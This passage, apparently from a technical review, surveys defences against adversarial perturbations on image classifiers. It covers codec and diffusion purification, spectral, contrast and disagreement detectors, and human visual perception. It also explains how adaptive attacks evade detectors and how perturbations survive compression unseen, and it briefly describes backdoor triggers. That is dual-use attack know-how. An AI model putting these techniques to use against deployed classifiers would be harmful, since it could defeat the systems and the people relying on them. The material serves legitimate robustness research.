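The rate is the number of bits, and the distortion is the difference from the original image. Realism measures how closely the codec's outputs as a group resemble real photographs as a group, so an output can be realistic without matching its original. When β is large, the decoder replaces detail that the encoder threw away with plausible new detail, such as new leaf texture on a tree. This may remove a fine perturbation in the original texture.

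Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, compared JPEG at quality 25 with two learned codecs. ELIC's training minimises distortion, while HiFiC's also rewards realism. The images came from Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes on which the undefended networks were nearly perfect. The table shows accuracy under the basic iterative method at 8/255, first when the attacker ignored the codec and then when the attack followed slopes through it:

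| Codec | ResNet-50, ignored | ResNet-50, attacked through | Transformer, ignored | Transformer, attacked through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | | 1% | |
| JPEG | 98% | 21% | 56% | 4% |
| ELIC | 98% | 28% | 97% | 20% |
| HiFiC | 96% | 20% | 98% | 8% |

The learned codecs gave almost complete protection against an attacker who ignored them, but lost most of their benefit when the attacker took them into account. In that case, HiFiC did no better than JPEG on ResNet-50.

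In *Keep It Real*, the same team argues that realistic output is what makes a codec hard to attack. They used the full ImageNet task and added two codecs, CRDR and MRIC, whose realism the user can adjust. For most codecs they tried several adaptive attacks. One follows the codec's true slopes, another treats the codec's slope as 1, and a third replaces its slopes with those of a U-Net, a network trained to imitate the codec. These are the lowest accuracies that any attack reached on ResNet-50:

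| Codec | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC (Hyperprior with realism) | 61.5% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 16.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
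| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

ELIC beat HiFiC at 4/255, so realism is not the only factor. The codecs with adjustable realism, CRDR and MRIC, give a cleaner comparison, and in both, more realism meant higher accuracy under attack. Part of the gain comes from better accuracy on clean images, because realistic output has fewer of the artefacts that confuse a classifier. But the share of clean accuracy kept under attack at 4/255 also rose from low to high realism, from 35% to 56% for CRDR and from 51% to 62% for MRIC.

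Most of these attacks took only 10 steps, which was too few. At 4/255, accuracy with realistic CRDR was 36.1% after 10 steps, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. The 400-step results, on 5,000 images, are the better guide:

| Codec | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 71.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.1% | 19.6% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
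| CRDR, high realism | 62.0% | 36.9% | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |

Realism still helps, but a codec that leaves 19% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 is a weak defence. Eleven adversarially trained classifiers scored between 58% and 71% at that budget without a codec. Putting CRDR in front of them lowered the accuracy of all eleven by about 4 to 6 points. Peck and Goossens found that their recovery step slightly raised the accuracy of such classifiers, but the attack in that test did not take the recovery step into account.

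### Is it only gradient masking?

Gradient masking can make a defence appear robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker, even though successful perturbations are plentiful. Hyperprior is a clear case. When the attack followed Hyperprior's own gradients at 4/255, accuracy stayed at 78.8%, the same as on clean images. When it followed the U-Net's gradients instead, accuracy fell to 1.0%. Replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers left accuracy almost unchanged from 78.8%, so those gradients contained essentially no information.

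*Keep It Real* gives several reasons why masking doesn't explain the benefit of realism. With 400 steps, accuracy with realistic CRDR fell to 1.3% at 16/255, which could not have happened if its slopes were as useless as Hyperprior's. The U-Net's slopes usually worked less well than CRDR's own, the opposite of what happened with Hyperprior. The team also measured how jagged the classifier's loss is around an image, since a jagged loss makes slopes misleading. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR, so realism did not make the loss more jagged.

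These arguments support the comparison between low and high realism better than they support the absolute figures. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.054 without a codec and about six times that with either version of CRDR. At 16/255, attacks using the U-Net's slopes did better after 10 steps than attacks using CRDR's own. When the defence passed each image through CRDR several times, attacks that simulated only some of the passes did better than those that simulated all of them, and the team accepts that some masking remains. A better attack could therefore lower the 19.2% accuracy further. More steps of the same attack would probably not lower it much, because accuracy at 4/255 fell by less than two points between 100 and 400 steps.

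### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, from 2022, uses a diffusion model as the purifier. It adds noise to the input in small steps,

xₜ = √αₜ · xₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) · noise,

where αₜ is slightly below 1, so each step fades the image a little and adds some static. It stops while the main shapes are still visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and fills in detail that it has learned from photographs. The noise is meant to drown the perturbation, so that the model rebuilds the scene without it.

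Adding noise to an image and then rebuilding it with the model should remove static much better than smooth perturbations. Suppose, for example, that the added noise has a standard deviation of 40 grey levels. A change of 8 grey levels is then hard to detect at any single pixel. But the noise averages out to about 1 grey level over a blotch of 40 by 40 pixels, so a blotch 8 grey levels strong is still clearly visible, and the model may well rebuild it as part of the scene.

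In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) found that purification moved adversarial images farther from the originals. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the average L2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64, which corresponds to a typical change of about 5 grey levels rising to about 17. Two variants that add less randomness also increased the distance. Purification did make the images, as a group, statistically more like clean ones, but the size of that improvement did not reliably predict accuracy.

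The purifier brings different inputs closer together. Yuezhang and Wei purified many slightly altered copies of one image, using the same random noise for each. The copies started about 1.00 from their common centre and ended about 0.24 from it. As with compression, the perturbation that matters is T(x + d) − T(x), which can shrink even though both outputs move away from x. In their mathematical analysis, the shrinking occurs in directions that lead away from the set of natural images, while changes along the set largely remain. This supports the projection argument, except that the purifier also moves every image to a new, partly random place.

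The randomness makes attacks hard to evaluate. Yuezhang and Wei report that estimates of DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 have fallen from 70.6% in the original tests to about 46% when attackers computed the full gradients and averaged them over many noise draws. Accuracy was 16.8% when the attacker knew the exact noise, which is a worst case because attackers usually can't know it. Yuezhang and Wei regard the protection that remains in this case as genuine and attribute the rest to gradient masking that averaging fails to remove. The masking still helps a defender whose noise is unpredictable, but a better attack could reduce that benefit.

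The computation that diffusion models need also limits testing. *Keep It Real* includes a small attack on a later diffusion purifier at 8/255. The test used only 64 images and a shortened version of the defence, but still took two days on two large processors. After allowing for errors on clean images, accuracy was about 20%, compared with 8.9% for realistic CRDR after the same number of steps. Another test, on 100 images, used a U-Net that imitated the purifier to compute the attack. The attack failed, with accuracy at 69% under attack and 68% without it, even though the attacker knew about the defence. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust, unless the attack's gradients are known to be useful.

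### Testing the prediction

Almost all the perturbations in these tests came from ordinary attacks, which don't require perturbations to be smooth or resemble natural images. The tests show how well purifiers remove such perturbations, but not whether natural-looking ones resist removal.

The most direct support is that a trained denoiser gave no protection against Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations. The results for Cai and colleagues' wavelet attack are less encouraging. Thresholding should mostly preserve changes to a photograph's larger wavelet coefficients, but it undid the attack almost as often when the attack changed only those coefficients as when it could change any of them.

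A small lead for the wrong class could explain the second result. Thresholding also changes the photograph itself, and if the lead is small enough, any slight change may restore the right class. The same could happen to a perturbation that lies entirely within the set of natural images, especially with a diffusion purifier, which moves images several times farther than the perturbation did. Räber and colleagues likewise found Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool perturbations easier to defend against, which they suggest is because both attacks search for minimal changes. To resist purification, a perturbation probably needs both a plausible shape and a large lead for the wrong class.

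Adaptive attacks offer some indirect evidence. In *Keep It Real*, attacks through CRDR produced perturbations that followed the structure of the photograph and concentrated on the edges of objects. The attack had no rule favouring such shapes, but it ended up with them because noise spread evenly over the picture did not get through the codec. With high realism, the attack could also alter the texture that the codec invented while the output still looked realistic. An attacker who can optimise through a purifier may therefore get a natural-looking perturbation without choosing a prior.

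A prior should matter more to someone who can't optimise through the purifier. People who add protective perturbations to photographs before publishing them usually can't, because anyone who copies the pictures can choose a purifier later, including one that didn't exist when they were published.

None of the studies of sparse recovery, learned codecs or diffusion purification described here compared smooth, photograph-guided or generated perturbations with ordinary ones that were the same size and gave the wrong class the same lead. A fair test would need to make this comparison both with an attacker who knows the purifier and with one who doesn't. It would also need the same controls as a test of compression and, for generated images, human labels.

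## How automatic detectors find perturbations

A defender can also leave an image as it is and try to tell whether someone has altered it. A perturbation detector gives each image a score and flags the image when the score passes a threshold. The score may be based on the image's spectrum, its local contrast, the change in the classifier's output when the image is processed, or the difference between the image and a reconstruction of it. Other detectors use the activity in a classifier's hidden layers. *MEAD* (2022), a comparison of detectors, distinguishes supervised detectors, which learn from both clean and perturbed images, from unsupervised detectors, which learn only from clean images.

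### Evidence in the spectrum

Static is easiest to detect at high frequencies, where photographs have little power. To see how much evidence it leaves, consider a single DCT coefficient c. Let S be its average squared value in unaltered photographs, and D the average squared value of what the perturbation adds. Suppose that both follow bell curves centred on zero and are independent. An unaltered coefficient then has variance S, and an altered one has variance S + D. A detector that knows S and D can calculate how many times likelier the observed c is if someone altered the image. The logarithm of that ratio is

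(c²/2) · [1/S − 1/(S + D)] − ½ ln(1 + D/S).

In altered images c² averages S + D, so the average evidence per coefficient is

(D/S − ln(1 + D/S)) / 2.

Static of 10 grey levels has power D = 100 at every frequency. It provides 0.153 units of evidence per coefficient where the image's power S is 100, but only about 0.000025 where S is 10,000. If the coefficients are independent, their evidence adds up. Evidence of a thousand to one is 6.9 units, which takes about 45 coefficients where S is 100 and about 278,000 where S is 10,000, more than the 150,528 in a 224 by 224 colour image.

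The same formula can compare whole perturbations. In one example, a photograph's brightness has a standard deviation of 50 grey levels and its power follows the squared law exactly. Static of 8 grey levels, equal in red, green and blue, provides about 500 units of evidence. Soft blotches with the same total energy, made from the 7 by 7 corner of the DCT table, provide about 0.3, or about 4 at twice the strength.

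Real detectors do much worse than 500 units, because they don't have the photograph's original spectrum for comparison. In this example the static raises the power of the finest pattern by about 55%, and most others by less. The difference in power between gravel and a blurred background is far larger. The model also includes only the power at each frequency. Edges in photographs link many coefficients, and an attacker chooses each perturbation to suit the image. This detector can therefore miss a smooth perturbation that is easy to find by other means.

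A detector trained on one family of perturbations can learn such a signature. If the perturbation always shifts a coefficient by the same known amount m, instead of by a random amount, the evidence is m²/(2S). With m = 10 and S = 10,000 this is 0.005, about 200 times as much as for a random shift of the same power. Few attacks repeat a pattern so exactly, but many have regularities that a trained detector can learn. For example, the fast method moves nearly every pixel value by exactly the full budget, and a low-frequency attack may change only the coefficients in a fixed corner of the DCT table.

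Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, tested how well a spectral detector carries over from one backdoor trigger pattern to another. Backdoor attacks are a different threat from adversarial perturbations. The attacker adds a faint pattern, the trigger, to some of the images that others will use to train a classifier. The trained classifier then gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. In their own attack, the encoder spends more bits on alternate squares of a checkerboard, so those squares keep more fine detail after compression. They compared this attack with FTrojan, an older one whose trigger is made from faint frequency patterns. To help FTrojan's trigger survive the first compression, they spent extra bits on fine detail.

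Their detector is a linear classifier that uses the logarithm of the power at each frequency. The table gives its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on altered and on clean images, for held-out images with the trigger it had trained on. Guessing gives 50%. The other columns show how often the trigger still worked after a second compression, with JPEG:

| Trigger | Detection | JPEG quality 50 | Quality 75 | Quality 90 |
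|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 2 by 2 | 86.9% | 79.6% | 95.7% | 97.1% |
| Checkerboard, 8 by 8 | 71.0% | 73.3% | 88.9% | 96.6% |
| FTrojan | 58.7% | 10.8% | 17.9% | 25.6% |

Of the three triggers, those that survived compression better were easier to detect. This is the opposite of what one would expect if surviving compression also made a pattern harder to detect. But three triggers are too few to establish a rule, and a trigger has to be consistent enough for a network to learn it, which probably helps a detector too.

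The detector did poorly on patterns it had not been trained on. After training on the 8 by 8 checkerboard, it scored 60.5% on the 2 by 2 version and 52.5% on FTrojan. A more flexible detector might generalize better. Researchers have also tried DCT-based detection on the query attacks ECLIPSE, SimBA and Square Attack, which the next section discusses along with visibility.

### Local contrast

Natural-scene-statistics detectors look at each pixel relative to its surroundings. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) describes one that uses the normalised brightness

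n = (I − μ) / (σ + C),

where I is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness around it, and C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The detector fits a generalised Gaussian curve to the histogram of n and records the curve's variance and its shape β. An ordinary bell curve has β = 2, and lower values mean a sharper peak and longer tails. Perturbations change these numbers.

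If C is 1 and the brightness of a patch of sky varies by 1 grey level, the normalised values have a spread of 0.5. Adding static of 4 grey levels raises the local variation to about 4.1 and the spread to 0.80. On gravel, where the brightness varies by 30 grey levels, the spread is 0.97 with or without the static. Most of the evidence of a perturbation is therefore in flat areas, where the smooth perturbations of Zhang and colleagues change slowly. Their tool for magnifying faint patterns uses nearly the same normalisation, and their example still looked like the original after magnification. This suggests such perturbations might escape a natural-scene-statistics detector, although a trained detector may pick up differences that people can't see.

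Results for ordinary attacks are uneven. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) tested a detector of this type, trained on projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack similar to the basic iterative method, with an L-infinity budget. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the detector worked very well except against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The review also reports poor results against DeepFool, PGD with other budgets and an attack that changes only a few pixels. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) ranks the method as the best supervised detector when several attacks target the same image at once, though the best of several detectors may still miss many attacks.

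### Disagreement before and after processing

Feature squeezing uses the fragility of perturbations to find them. The defender runs the classifier on the image x and on a processed copy T(x), then compares the two lists of class probabilities, g(x) and g(T(x)). The score is

‖g(x) − g(T(x))‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences, which lies between 0 and 2. If processing barely changes the answer for a clean photograph but undoes the attack on a perturbed one, a high score indicates an attack. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes three kinds of processing: storing colours with fewer bits, a median filter, and a filter that averages similar patches from different parts of the picture. The detector calculates a score for each and uses the highest.

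The defender sets the threshold at a value that at most 5% of legitimate images exceed, without needing any perturbed images. For ImageNet photographs and the small network MobileNet, the threshold was about 1.21, and the detector caught 85.9% of successful perturbations. The overall detection rates were 98.2% on MNIST and 84.5% on CIFAR-10.

Suppose the earlier cat photograph has been perturbed so that the classifier gives "dog" 95%, "cat" 3% and everything else 2%. If the filter restores "cat" to 90%, with 6% for "dog" and 4% for everything else, the score is 0.89 + 0.87 + 0.02 = 1.78, well above the threshold. If the perturbation survives the filter and "dog" still gets 85%, with 10% for "cat" and 5% for everything else, the score is only 0.20.

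If the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of at least q both before and after processing, the two lists of probabilities overlap by at least q, and the score is at most 2(1 − q). When q is 40%, this limit is 1.2, just below the ImageNet threshold. The detector therefore misses any perturbation that keeps the wrong class at 40% or more through every filter, so perturbations that survive the filters more reliably are better at evading this test.

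The experimental results show the same link. The table compares how often MobileNet labelled perturbed images correctly after a 2 by 2 median filter with how often the disagreement score from the same filter revealed the successful perturbations. Where an attack had two versions with different target classes, the table gives both:

| Attack | Correct after filtering | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 22% | 35.8% |
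| Basic iterative | 28% | 42.2% |
| DeepFool | 72% | 71.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 75%, 81% | 95.8%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 81%, 84% | 89.4%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, few pixels | 85%, 85% | 98.2%, 100% |

Each attack had only about 50 images, but the pattern is clear. The filter undid few of the perturbations from the two simplest attacks, and the detector missed most of them. The classifier also started with less confidence in the wrong class on the fast method's images, 64% on average, which limits how far the probabilities can move. Low confidence doesn't explain the misses for the basic iterative method, where it averaged 99.7%.

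None of these attacks was designed to survive the filters, but *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an attack that was. It finds perturbations that remain adversarial after both colour reduction and smoothing, then keeps the classifier's answer similar enough for the score to stay below the threshold. The same approach should work if the detector uses JPEG, since Shin and Song's combined attack usually produced the same wrong label with and without compression.

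A detector can be harder to evade if it compares raw scores, rather than probabilities, before and after processing an image. In a two-class problem, if the wrong class leads by 35 before processing and by 5 afterwards, its raw lead drops by 30 but its probability falls only from almost 100% to 99.3%. To evade a detector that compares raw scores, an attacker has to keep the lead steady as well as keep the label wrong.

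In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) looked for signs that an image had been perturbed to mislead AI-image detectors. When they applied a 3 by 3 median filter, the raw score from a simple classifier on top of CLIP shifted by an average of 31 for perturbed images and 0.85 for real ones. Converting the scores to probabilities and back reduced the 31 to 0.30 because of the computer's limited precision.

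The signal depended heavily on the AI-image detector. EFFORT, the best of the six tested, separated the paper's own perturbed images from clean ones with an AUROC of 98%, and images perturbed by other methods with 81–89%. The paper's own attack had simulated JPEG compression at quality 80 but not a median filter, so a perturbation that survives one kind of processing may still be exposed by another. Compressing the images at quality 80 before the test lowered EFFORT's AUROC to 79% for the paper's own attack and 58–72% for the others. At quality 70, EFFORT was no better than guessing on face swaps.

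### When compression looks like an attack

Kim and colleagues also tried to detect perturbations from how eight AI-image detectors respond to cropping. They took three crops of each image and recorded how each detector's output changed, which gave 24 numbers per image. A random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, used these numbers to separate perturbed generated images from unperturbed ones with an AUROC of 98.1%.

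They then altered 20 real photographs in ordinary ways and used cosine similarity to compare the detector's 24 numbers for these images with those for suspected attacks. A similarity of 1 means the same pattern of changes. JPEG compression produced a pattern very similar to that of the suspected attacks, scoring 0.921 at quality 50, 0.964 at 70 and 0.952 at 80. Faint random noise scored 0.890, and the other alterations, including blur and rotation, scored between 0.64 and 0.83.

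The consequences appeared in a larger set of test images. The organisers had not recorded how each image had been processed, so Kim and colleagues estimated its JPEG quality from the visible edges between blocks:

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50–59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60–69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70–79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80–89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
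| 90 and above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The false-alarm rate over all 6,002 images was about 27%. The attack simulated JPEG compression while making its perturbations, so they may resemble compression more than other perturbations do. Kim and colleagues report that training with compressed real images helped in a small test (AUROC 95.2%), but they do not show that this solves the problem on the larger set.

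A detector based on hidden layers failed for another reason. It measured the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an image's features lie from a class average, relative to the usual spread. In a trial with 100 images per category, combining the distances from five layers gave an AUROC of 100%. On the full test set, the same method found none of the 1,002 perturbed images that Kim and colleagues had made. They had recalculated the averages and spreads on the larger collection, and typical distances had grown almost sevenfold, so the decision rule from the trial no longer worked.

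### What is left after rebuilding

Another approach is to rebuild the image and examine the difference. If R is the rebuilding program, the residue of a perturbed image is

x + d − R(x + d).

If R recovers the original x, the residue is exactly d. If R leaves the perturbation untouched, the residue is roughly x − R(x), which is just the detail R would remove from the clean photograph. A smooth perturbation that survives JPEG compression should therefore leave little trace in a JPEG residue. MagNet, one of the detectors *MEAD* describes, rebuilds the image with an autoencoder and relies partly on the size of the resulting residue.

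Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, used residues for a different purpose: to identify which attack had made a perturbation. They assumed that the defender already knew the image was perturbed. Their 17 classes covered four attacks at four budgets each, plus an attack that pastes a visible patch into the picture. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of these inputs:

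| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The true perturbation | 99.4% |
| Residue after JPEG, quality 75 | 85.1% |
| Residue after JPEG, quality 25 | 84.5% |
| Residue after compressed sensing | 55.4% |
| The perturbed image itself | 54.8% |

Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time, so even the perturbed images contained clues about which attack was used, though accuracy varied widely between training runs. The near-perfect accuracy on the true perturbations shows that different attacks leave distinct patterns. After JPEG compression, the residue still contained enough of these patterns to help identify the attack.

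Compressed sensing did not help. The program kept a random sample of the pixels and looked for a sparse image that matched them. This probably removed much of the photograph's detail along with the perturbation, so the residue contained a lot of both. A rebuilding program that can fill in missing data does not work well for this purpose unless it can also separate the two.

Small perturbations were the hardest to identify. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four weaker versions of one attack, accuracy stayed at 97.2% with the true perturbations but fell to 72.1% with JPEG residues. They did not include smooth perturbations or attackers who tried to disguise their method.

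*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate the residue directly. The network learns to move a perturbed image in a straight line towards the clean one, so the correct first step points from x + d to x and has the same length as d. The detector's score is the squared length of the step the network predicts. When the attacker did not know about the network, the detector caught PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 almost perfectly, and larger ones more easily than smaller ones.

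The detector that estimates perturbation size works best on large perturbations. It was generally weaker than an existing detector, BEYOND, on the smaller Carlini-Wagner perturbations. BEYOND compares an image with altered copies of itself and tests for disagreement, which works best on fragile perturbations, as Carlini-Wagner ones often are. Combining the two detectors might catch more attacks, but could also raise the false alarms of both.

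### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows the detector can treat it as a second classifier to fool. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did this with ten detectors from seven papers. A typical version of their adaptive attack minimises

‖d‖² + c · (ℓ_class + ℓ_detector),

where ℓ_class falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label, ℓ_detector falls as the detector's alarm weakens, and c sets how much these matter compared with the size of the perturbation. If the attack succeeds, the increase in size shows how much protection the detector added. Here are the average L2 sizes for four of the detectors:

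| Detector measures | Images | Size without detector | Size with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image, with a second network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Hidden layers, with a second network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network switch off at random | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first detector caught 98% of perturbations from an attacker who ignored it, but an attacker who took it into account succeeded every time with perturbations only about 13% larger. On MNIST, evading the last two detectors required changes that people might begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the similarity test failed even against an attacker who ignored it, because 80% of the perturbed images scored as more typical than the originals.

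The random disagreement test was the strongest of the ten. Carlini and Wagner's first attack used a poorly chosen loss, and the test still detected 60% of the perturbations. They then optimised against many random versions of the network at once, much as EOT averages over transformations, and evaded the test 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, evading it took perturbations about five times as large, though these were still too small to see.

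Using PCA, some researchers had found that perturbations relied more than clean images did on the patterns that vary least across a collection of images. On MNIST, the difference came from the borders, which are almost always black in the originals but not in perturbed copies. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference. They also made perturbations that changed only the most variable patterns, and the PCA detector missed them. This result closely matches the spectral model, because these perturbations put their power where S was large.

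Some later detectors have not been tested against adaptive attacks. Nicholson and Emanuele ran no such tests, and Kim and colleagues warn that an attack aimed at EFFORT could evade both its ordinary judgement and the median-filter test. Collaert and colleagues tested their detector only against attackers who were unaware of it, but they tested their purifiers with DiffHammer, a strong adaptive attack on random purification. The best purifier kept 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the PGD-trained version, whose network is close to the one in their detector, kept only 1.2%. This suggests that an informed attacker could manipulate the detector network's estimates, though it doesn't measure detection.

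### When altered images are rare

A detector that looks accurate in an experiment can be nearly useless if most images are clean. Let π be the share of altered images, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

On ImageNet, feature squeezing detects 85.9% of altered images and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones. If half the images are altered, about 94% of alarms are correct. But if a website receives a million images and only 100 are altered, the detector finds about 86 of them and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 580 is correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could raise a false alarm on at most about one clean image in 11,600.

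AUROC and balanced accuracy are therefore poor measures of whether a detector is practical. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms in the example. The test images also need to resemble the ones the detector will receive, because a threshold set on lightly compressed photographs may fail on heavily compressed ones.

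A detector also needs more evidence when altered images are rare. If one image in 10,000 is altered, the detector needs about 9.2 units of evidence in the spectral model before a flagged image is as likely to be altered as not. In the earlier example, the static gave an ideal detector about 500 units, while the soft blotches of equal energy gave it 0.3.

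## What people notice, and a joint test of survival, detection and visibility

The soft blotches in the last example would give a spectral detector almost no signal, but a person might see them at once. Whether people notice a perturbation depends on its strength, how coarse it looks at their viewing distance, and the image content underneath it.

### Contrast sensitivity

The contrast of a wave is how far its brightness rises above and falls below the average, divided by that average. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* defines the contrast threshold as the contrast a person needs to detect a wave at a given level of performance. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by this threshold. Both change with spatial frequency. Vision researchers measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle because the same pattern looks finer from farther away.

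At a distance of 57 cm, one degree covers about 1 cm of the screen. If the pixels are 0.25 mm wide, that is 40 pixels per degree, and a 224-pixel image is 5.6 degrees wide. From twice the distance, every pattern has twice as many cycles per degree:

| Pattern in a 224-pixel image | Wavelength | 40 pixels per degree | 80 pixels per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest wave in the soft blotches | 75 pixels | 0.5 cycles per degree | 1.1 |
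| Cutoff of the r = 1/8 corner | 16 pixels | 2.5 | 5 |
| Light and dark on alternate pixels | 2 pixels | 20 | 40 |

The second row describes the low-frequency attack of Guo and colleagues, whose patterns stop at 14 full cycles across the picture.

People see waves of medium spatial frequency best. *Beauty and the beholder* puts the population's average peak at about 4 cycles per degree, with individual peaks between 2 and 6. Sensitivity falls sharply above the peak and more gently below it. In *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss*, 15 people with normal vision had an average peak at 2.18 cycles per degree, where their sensitivity was about 155, meaning they could detect a contrast of about 0.65%. On a typical screen, a wave that swings one grey level above and below mid-grey has a contrast of about 1.7%, so even a one-level change can be visible on a plain background.

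Perturbations in the r = 1/8 corner are therefore hard to hide at this viewing distance. About three quarters of the corner's patterns have frequencies between 1.25 and 3.5 cycles per degree, close to peak sensitivity, while most of the energy in static is at frequencies people see poorly. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that low-frequency perturbations were visible at 16/255 but unrestricted ones were not. Still smoother perturbations should be harder to see, but Guo and colleagues' attack failed on 44% of images when they restricted it to patterns as smooth as the blotches.

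Viewing conditions can change the comparison. Enlarging the picture fourfold brings the finest static down to 5 cycles per degree, where people see it much better. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines 18 sets of measurements into one formula that also includes brightness, colour, pattern size and distance from the point of gaze. The formula's error is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5. It applies to simple patterns on uniform backgrounds, so predicting what people see in a photograph also requires a model of masking.

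### How texture hides a change

Masking is the loss of sensitivity to one pattern when another is in the same place. Watson, Gale and colleagues (1994), in *DCT Basis Function Visibility*, measured it with the 8 by 8 DCT patterns that JPEG uses. They first showed single patterns on plain grey and found the best sensitivity near 3.7 cycles per degree. They then laid one pattern over another and fitted this rule to the thresholds:

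m = t · max(1, (f · c / t)^0.396).

Here t is the threshold on plain grey, c is the contrast of the masking pattern and m is the threshold when the mask is present. The factor f is 1 when the two patterns have the same frequency and shrinks towards zero as their frequencies move apart. If the mask has the same frequency as the other pattern and ten times the threshold contrast, the threshold rises by a factor of 2.5.

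Masking is asymmetric under the fitted rule. When the mask has half the screen's full contrast, a coarse pattern with one half-cycle per block doubles the threshold for a fine pattern with seven, but the fine pattern does not raise the threshold for the coarse one. Gravel should therefore hide static much better than it hides soft blotches. The masking data came from one observer looking at single blocks, so the exact numbers may not apply to whole photographs.

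*Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2018) turns masking into a simple measure of visibility. The measure divides the change at each pixel by the standard deviation of the brightness in the 3 by 3 square around it, and adds up the results. A change of 8 grey levels counts as 8 where the standard deviation is 1 level, and as 0.27 where it is 30. The measure doesn't account for spatial frequency, so on gravel it reduces the score of a broad blotch as much as that of fine static.

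### Why survival and invisibility pull apart

JPEG's designers wanted to discard what people cannot see. Watson and colleagues describe how to choose the quantisation steps so that no rounding error exceeds its visibility threshold. Since rounding can move a coefficient by at most half a step, the step that compresses the image most while meeting this condition is twice the threshold.

On a plain background, a perturbation's coefficient also needs to exceed half a quantization step to survive. With an encoder tuned this way, any perturbation too faint to see rounds to zero, so an attacker who wants one to survive compression and stay invisible is working against the design of the format.

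At high quality settings, real encoders use rounding steps smaller than the visibility thresholds, so an invisible change can survive. Texture also helps, because in busy areas rounding does not weaken a perturbation on average, and masking hides it. This favours perturbations that follow the photograph, like those of Zhang and colleagues. But texture does not protect fine changes from resizing.

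JPEG rounds each block separately, but people combine what they see across blocks, which works against the attacker. Watson and colleagues found that sensitivity grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of blocks. A pattern repeated in all 784 blocks of the example would then be visible at about a fifth of the contrast needed in a single block. Some patterns may therefore be too faint to survive rounding in any one block but still be visible in the whole picture.

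### Why pixel distances mislead

Two images can look different despite a small pixel distance, or look alike despite a large one. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) demonstrate both in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Their examples of the second case are small photographs, shifted and rotated slightly, that look much the same as the originals even though some pixel values differ by at least 87% of the full range.

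For the first case, they ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. One group labelled unaltered images. Another labelled images perturbed to fool a network, and a third labelled images with about the same pixel distance that were meant to fool people as well. The table shows how often each group chose the correct label:

| Distance | Images | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
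|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L2 comparison is the cleanest because Sharif and colleagues gave every perturbation exactly the same L2 size and changed only its arrangement. They started one set of perturbations from images with high structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals and the other from images with low SSIM. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

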